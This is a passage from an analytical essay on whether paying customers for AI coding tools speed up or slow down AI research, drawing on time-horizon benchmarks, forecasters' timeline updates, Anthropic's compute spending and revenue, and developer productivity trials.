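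Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On a task that takes a person 10 minutes, a model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed about 88% of the time, while one with a 2-minute horizon would succeed about 20% of the time.

Market size, ease of checking and task length don't explain this weakness. Office workers spend much of their day in such programs, the benchmarks score the tasks automatically, and the tasks were short. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that the median task on OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, took people about 112 seconds. People got about 73% of the tasks right, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the poor results on a second benchmark, in which models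 can read the page's underlying text. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, because people publish their code but seldom publish recordings of themselves filling in forms.

Models had shorter horizons in computer use than in coding, but they were improving at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software had an obvious market but improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR used a different method for cars, though, and driving involves a different kind of AI system.

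METR's comparison can't show how models do where checking is difficult, because every field in it except driving has a benchmark that is easy to score. METR cites management and nursing as common, well-paid work whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks. The newer tests by Kinniment and colleagues fill a small part of this gap by including open-ended research tasks. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

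Freelance work better shows how well AI does tasks that are hard to check. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid projects, in fields such as architecture and video as well as software, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for one of its models.

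The low starting score shows that a large market wasn't enough to make models good at this work, at least not quickly. But automatic checking alone doesn't easily explain the rise since then. METR's formula gives a crude estimate of its speed. If every project took a person equally long, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the horizon to double 5.5 times with β at 0.6, or 3.3 times with β at 1. That is one doubling every two to four months, similar to the recent pace in software. The projects vary in length, so the real number could be quite different.

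Customers may have caused some of this rise, since labs have been buying more environments for office work. Coding skill may also carry over to other work. An agent can write a program to edit a video or draw a floor plan, and the habits of a good coding agent, such as checking a file before handing it in, help with almost any project.

METR also found that within freelance coding, a job's price did little to predict whether OpenAI's model o1 would succeed. This is weak evidence either way. If labs trained hardest on the best-paid work, models might do unusually well at expensive jobs, but those jobs are probably also harder, and the two effects could cancel out.

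### OpenAI's first Codex

OpenAI's first Codex also suggests that labs would have trained on code without revenue from coding assistants, because OpenAI trained it in 2021, before GitHub began charging for Copilot.

Expected revenue could have encouraged companies to train models on code before they had paying customers, just as drug companies start research many years before they have anyone to sell to. GitHub previewed Copilot in the same year that OpenAI trained Codex, and both companies presumably hoped that programmers would eventually pay.

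The first Codex is also better evidence about whether labs would have started training models to code without a market than about how far they would have gone. Adding code to the training of one existing model was a modest project by today's standards, and a lab without customers might have done far less than labs do now.

### Why labs' models differ

Checkability is the same for every lab, and so is most public code. If those were the only causes, models of equal general ability should be about equally good at coding. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores suggests otherwise. Such an analysis approximates the score *s* of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

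$$s_{mb} \approx \bar{s}_b + G_m a_b + C_m d_b$$

Here *s̄*<sub>b</sub> is the average score on benchmark *b*, *G*<sub>m</sub> is model *m*'s general ability and *C*<sub>m</sub> is its tendency to be stronger at agentic tasks than at mathematics and vision. *a*<sub>b</sub> and *d*<sub>b</sub> measure how much *G*<sub>m</sub> and *C*<sub>m</sub>, respectively, affect the score on that benchmark. Suppose general ability alone would give two models a score of 60 on both an agentic benchmark and a mathematical one. If each unit of *C* adds 3 points to the agentic score and takes 3 from the mathematical one, a model with *C* = 1 scores 63 on the agentic benchmark and 57 on the mathematical one, while a model with *C* = −1 scores 57 and 63.

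Claude models typically had a high *C*. Mathematics is also easy to check, so checkability can't explain why Claude was stronger at agentic tasks. Anthropic's choices probably do, which is good evidence that labs can steer training and don't all steer it the same way.

Claude's profile is weaker evidence that customers were the reason for Anthropic's training choices. Anthropic also wanted models that could help with its own research, and customers may have chosen Claude because it was already good at code. Repeating the analysis with 2026 models would help, because OpenAI and Google have since reorganised to compete in coding. If their models now have the same profile as Claude, competition for coding customers would be a likely cause, although efforts at all three companies to automate research could produce the same result.

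### How much later coding skill would have come

If the market didn't start the training but did enlarge it, removing the market would have delayed coding skill. Suppose a lab's training effort on code multiplies by *g* every year, and that without the market the effort would always have been smaller by a factor *k*. The lab would then need extra time Δ to reach the same effort, and therefore the same level of skill:

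$$g^{\Delta} = k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

If the effort grows fourfold a year and removing the market halves it, the delay is ln 2 / ln 4, or six months. Other values give these delays:

| Effort without the market | Doubles yearly | Grows fourfold yearly | Grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths as much | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Half as much | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
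| A quarter as much | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |

The formula works whether returns to training diminish quickly or slowly, because it depends only on when the lab reaches a given amount of effort. The delay is shorter when effort grows faster, since the lab makes up the missing training sooner.

No lab publishes *g*, so the fourfold figure is an assumption. Cursor's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks suggests that growth can be much faster for a while, though the number of tasks doesn't measure how much computing each one takes.

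The factor *k* depends on the lab's motives. If the customers disappeared, the imaginary lab that trains only for its own use would have no delay, and the one that trains only for customers would never train on code at all. The lab that trains for both would cut coding's share of its budget from 80% to 50%. Its effort would fall by a factor of 1.6, so *k* is 1.6, which means a delay of about four months if effort grows fourfold a year.

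Spillover from other training shortens the delay. If each unit of other training also counts as half a unit of coding training, the same cut reduces the lab's effective coding effort only from 90 units to 75, and the delay falls from about four months to less than two.

Labs' own demand for coding skill has grown. A coding model was of little use to a lab in 2021, but researchers now hand a good deal of their work to agents. Customers probably mattered more in the early years, and a lab that lost them today would still have strong reasons to train its models to code.

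Without coding customers, a lab would have less revenue and find it harder to attract investors. Suppose its total training budget shrank by a third, from 100 units to 67, while coding's share fell from 80% to 50%. Coding effort would fall from 80 units to 33, a factor of 2.4, which would delay coding skill by seven to eight months. Training on everything else would rise from 20 units to 33 despite the smaller budget.

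The most important assumption is that the market multiplies effort by a fixed factor. If the market instead makes effort grow faster, the delay gets longer every year. Suppose effort grows fourfold a year with customers and threefold without them. A level of skill that takes three years to reach with customers would come about nine months later without them, and a level that takes five years would come about sixteen months later. The delay would grow further if weaker coding agents slowed the research that helps labs train better models.

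Without the market, the field as a whole would have been delayed less than a typical lab would. If even one leading lab had trained heavily on code for its own research, coding agents would have appeared nearly as early as they did. Without strong evidence that the market changed the growth rate, a delay of a few months to a year seems most plausible.

### What forecasters do with revenue

Forecasters could include revenue as a cause of AI progress, because it pays for chips and training. The AI Futures Project has used it mostly as a sign of past progress.

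In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their main reasons were new models' results and a faster trend in METR's time horizons, but they also cited Claude Code's revenue as evidence of real-world change. A comment on the LessWrong copy suggested watching whether revenue from AI coding was about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers.

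Revenue became a formal part of the forecast in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made three estimates of how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, one from time horizons, one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and one from the leading lab's revenue. For the revenue estimate, they fitted a curve to past data and guessed the leading lab's revenue when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year.

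The authors acknowledge that this leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how many chips a lab uses to serve customers and how much it earns on each sale. They also expect growth to slow, and their median estimates of the current rate are 5 to 7 times a year. The choice of rate affects the date, because a tenfold increase in revenue would take 12 months at the old rate and 17 months at 5 times a year.

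Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further objections. If several labs have equally good models, competition can hold revenue down no matter how capable the models become. Revenue can also rise without better models when companies pay for trials or when suppliers finance their own customers.

The forecasting method given the most weight was based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028 without using revenue in the calculation.

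All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which struck Kokotajlo. The methods aren't independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it sounds. They feed into the same model of future progress, and better coding models raise time horizons, programmers' speed and sales together. After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland gave January 2030.

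Revenue has also come closer to forecasts than research gains have. According to an exchange at Second Thoughts about the *AI 2027* scenario, leading labs' revenue was at one point 80% of what the scenario had predicted, and it later overtook the prediction. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of its predicted level. Part of that shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's start. Still, for a time, revenue would have made research automation look much further along than it was.

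By November the forecasters no longer saw a shortfall. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI progress there had reached about 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening so soon. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason.

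None of the simple methods they list in November uses revenue:

| What the method extends or assumes | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
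| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |

The forecasters' full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to futures that match METR's estimate. They say their analysis of why the model had been wrong is preliminary.

These dates therefore don't depend on revenue as a measure of progress. Revenue may still affect them, because the full model includes trends in computing power, and labs need money from customers or investors to buy chips. If companies suddenly stopped buying coding assistants, the simple methods would give the same dates until smaller budgets began to slow the research.

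## Where commercial demand pulls away from AI research

Customers who pay for coding help can also hinder AI research. Serving them takes up chips that researchers want, and many of them would prefer a cheaper model to a more capable one. Office workers may become a larger market than programmers, and labs don't always sell the models that their own researchers use.

### Chips for customers and chips for research

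Anthropic had to rent a lot of computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that its computing and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. About half went on short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

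After a profitable second quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the loss came from short-term compute rentals and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, but Nolan reports that its margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive chips.

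Several estimates show how labs divide their computing between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers. Its 2025 estimate for Anthropic relies on press reports of the company's own projections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total computing bill was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), and serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

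| | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |

Anthropic's customers therefore seem to have used a smaller share of its computing in 2026 than in 2025, despite much higher revenue. The size of the drop is uncertain because the rows come from different kinds of source. But Kahn also reports that serving costs rose by only 135% in a year when revenue rose fourteenfold. Serving costs fell from about 88 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2025 to about 15 cents a year later.

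At that rate, each dollar's worth of chip time that Anthropic used to serve customers brought in nearly $7. Even if extra chips cost twice as much at short notice, that revenue would buy more than three times the chip time used to earn it, before wages and other expenses. Serving customers therefore provides more computing for research than it takes away, as long as chips are for sale. If none are, the lab can't yet use the money and researchers have to wait.

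Such a shortage would mainly affect researchers' experiments. Epoch AI finds that labs spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the final training runs of released models. A lab could protect its next big training run and still leave researchers with fewer chips for testing ideas.

Customer demand can cause a shortage of computing capacity and later help end it, as Anthropic's contracts show. In December 2025 the company told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. According to the article, the direct trigger was the surge in demand for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The commitments had grown to $895.4 billion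 by the November filing. Much of this capacity will take years to arrive, and Dina reports that deliveries under one $63 billion chip deal start in 2027.

Some of Anthropic's chip suppliers also compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX, another rival, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

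How much extra revenue helps AI research depends on whether money or chips are scarcer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. If so, another billion dollars from coding customers would add less research than it seems to, because investors would have supplied the money anyway.

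### What customers want besides skill

Many customers would rather pay less for the model they have than get a more capable one. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a business customer who thought some free-to-download models were "as good without the price tag". The consultancy Forrester reports in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations have cut back because of the cost. It expects Anthropic to prioritise Claude Code's running costs over new abilities in the near term.

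Suppose a strong model costs $3.30 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a weaker one costs a fifth as much and succeeds 80% of the time. If a failure costs nothing beyond the price of the attempt, the average benefit per task is:

| Value of a finished task | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $14.70 | $15.34 |
| $200 | $176.70 | $159.34 |

The weaker model is the better buy for any task worth less than about $26. As models get better at routine programming, extra skill may stop being worth the price for more of the market. Research tasks are usually worth much more, so a lab that trained for the routine customer would end up with models less capable than its own researchers need.

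Anthropic's price cuts have so far cost it little. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same usage and no cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% in the quarter instead of 47%. The filing also states that Claude Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches has to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before.

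Work to lower costs does help research, because OpenAI's researchers use far more agent time than almost any customer, and a model that needs half as many chips per task frees a lot of capacity for experiments. Meeting customers' other demands helps researchers less, because those demands often have little to do with whether a model can run an experiment. For example, Cursor improved its completion tool largely by withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, and Mowshowitz mentions concerns about data retention among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower sales.

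Flat monthly plans create another conflict, since the heaviest users cost the lab most and pay no more than anyone else. In April 2026, some people found Claude Code missing from the $20 plan. After a backlash, Anthropic called the change a limited test, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). A lab that is short of chips has good reason to push heavy users towards paying by the token, but it may lose some of the programmers who would later have persuaded their employers to buy.

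### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that labs would earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research. Their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starts with the sources of past growth. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and the same amount to public research, or about a fifth in total. Most of the rest came from more capital, better management and learning on the job.

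American employers pay about 20 times as much for labour in general as for research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the estimated effect for research. A company that wants to create the most value should therefore automate whatever work the economy pays most for. Research also benefits many people besides the firm that pays for it, which gives the firm less reason to do it.

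AI research might be an exception, because better AI could speed up the search for still better AI. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this loop would run far on a fixed number of chips, since researchers need experiments as well as ideas. They point to an estimate for American manufacturing in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. This number, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. A standard formula for research output with labour *L* and computing *K* is

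$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

When σ approaches 1, this becomes the less rigid model used earlier for research output, with α at 0.5. If *L* and *K* both start at 1 and *K* stays there, research speeds up as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
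| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.0 times |

If σ is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research only five times as fast until the lab got more chips. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and evidence from factories may be a poor guide to it.

Their last argument is that research jobs need more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can do the others, such as handling samples and coordinating people, it should be able to do most ordinary jobs too. But medical research fits this argument better than AI research does, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers.

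Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the whole economy, a lab could still gain the most by automating AI research. Their advice to labs compares office agents with models that help biologists and doctors, but a lab that automates AI research improves everything it sells, including office agents. It also keeps that benefit until its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making much the same argument.

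Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives a very rough idea of what a lead is worth. If it had kept growing at the second quarter's rate of 144%, it would have been about $28.2 billion, or $11.2 billion more than it was. No company could have kept up that pace for long, but if weaker models caused even a tenth of the gap, they cost Anthropic over $1 billion in revenue that quarter.

Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Erdil and Barnett noted that years of better programming tools hadn't noticeably sped up research, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the newest tools have. And models became strong at mathematics and code well before they could reliably click through office software, contrary to what the essay would lead one to expect. Erdil and Barnett later helped found Mechanize, the start-up that sells coding environments to labs.

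### Office agents that write code

The move to office work is already under way. Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 and began merging it with its chat product in September. Anthropic states in its filing that Cowork's adoption has outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. The comparison favors Cowork, because Anthropic had far more customers to offer it to than it had for Claude Code in early 2025. Office users spend about a twentieth as much each as the heaviest Claude Code users, although many companies have 20 times as many office users.

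OpenAI has moved in the same direction by turning its Codex desktop app into the general ChatGPT app. It extended a coding product to office work instead of building a new product for it, which suggests that coding agents and office agents have a lot in common.

Cowork reads files, works in other applications and completes long tasks, while hiding the underlying code from the user. Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to add up 100 receipts. If the agent copies each one into a spreadsheet by clicking, and gets each right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. It could instead write a short program to read the files, test the program on a few receipts and compare the total with the bank statement. How well the office tool does this job therefore depends largely on coding skill.

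An office agent can't work out by running code whether a dinner was a legitimate expense, or how to word an awkward letter to a supplier. Customers with such problems want judgement and tact, which are harder to score. A lab could measure how much coding matters in office work by giving agents the same jobs with and without the ability to run programs. If success rates barely changed, office customers would be paying for something quite different from what programmers buy.

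How much office agents depend on code affects how labs divide their training. In the earlier budget model, coding received 80% of training when its market was twice the size of the other market. If the market for office work grew to the same size as coding's and the work had nothing in common with coding, coding's share would fall to 50%. But if office agents depend heavily on code, office customers would keep paying for much of the same training.

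### Models that customers can't buy

A lab can use a model in its own research before, or without, selling it. Google, for example, plans to train models on its private code. Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a delay Amodei described as an experiment.

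The wait restricts researchers much less than the pause on releases restricts customers. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 60 days and each one makes its researchers 10% more productive than the last. If they wait 14 days to use each model, they lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work in every 60, or about 2%. The pause on releases has no fixed end, so researchers could be using a model for months before customers can buy it.

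Holding back new models weakens the connection between sales and research. While Anthropic withholds a model, it earns little from the model and gets no records of ordinary customers using it. The chips that would have served those customers are free for other work, so researchers may gain a little in the short run. But a long pause would reduce the revenue that pays for more chips, especially if rivals kept selling their newest models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to train coding models only if it expects to sell them eventually.

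Better coding skill can make a model harder to sell. A model that can find and repair a security flaw in a bank's software can often exploit the flaw too. Filters have to allow repairs and block attacks, which is difficult because much of the work is the same. If filters improve more slowly than models, labs may keep more of their best coding models for their own staff and a few trusted customers.

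Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A lab can delay one training run and still make progress through smaller experiments, which Anthropic said would continue.

### The slowdown in Anthropic's growth

Coding customers can fund research only as long as they keep buying. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second. Even at 47% a quarter, a company's revenue would be about 4.7 times as high after a year.

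Anthropic's slowdown could mean that customers wanted less AI or that they bought it elsewhere. Mowshowitz favours the second explanation and puts much of the blame on weaker models, but also mentions claims that use drops in the summer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) avoids the problem by combining the two labs' run-rate revenue, which rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Total demand was therefore still growing very fast when Anthropic slowed.

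Early signs don't support Mowshowitz's expectation that Anthropic's growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter. The company's run rate rose 25%, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October. The two figures come from different sources and may not use exactly the same formula.

Customers could also leave quickly, as Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their use or stop with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its own obligations are much firmer. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), it has to pay $69.8 billion for computing by the end of September 2027. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Tully calculates that 70% of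 the $630 billion in deals described in the first version of the filing can't be canceled.

If coding customers left, Anthropic would still have most of the chips it had ordered. For a while its researchers might have more computing power than ever, but the company would be paying for it from its savings. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which would cover about two years of payments at the coming year's rate.

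### Whether coding tools raise output

Demand should last longer if the tools save programmers time. METR tested whether they do in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

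The trial shows that programmers can be badly wrong about their own speed. But it covered a small group of experts using tools that are now very old, so it doesn't show that today's agents slow people down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. The margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR also found that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Many held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

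Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for 40% of them but saves only 5% on the rest. The average saving is 23%, but if developers kept all the tasks that AI halves out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 5%. METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit and decided to change the design. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is also evidence of demand, though people can become attached to a tool because it makes their work more pleasant.

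Larger studies found gains even from early tools. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined results from experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The estimate is imprecise, and completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean producing more useful software. The difference from METR's first trial makes sense, because experts working on code they know well have the least to gain from suggestions.

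None of these trials tested the agents that account for most of the spending in late 2026. Those agents can do much longer tasks, but they cost far more than a $10 subscription to Copilot. The engineer in the earlier example costs $10,000 a month. An 18% saving, which is METR's estimate for returning developers, would be worth $1,800, barely enough to cover a heavy user's bill of $1,500. A 4% saving would cover only $400 of it.
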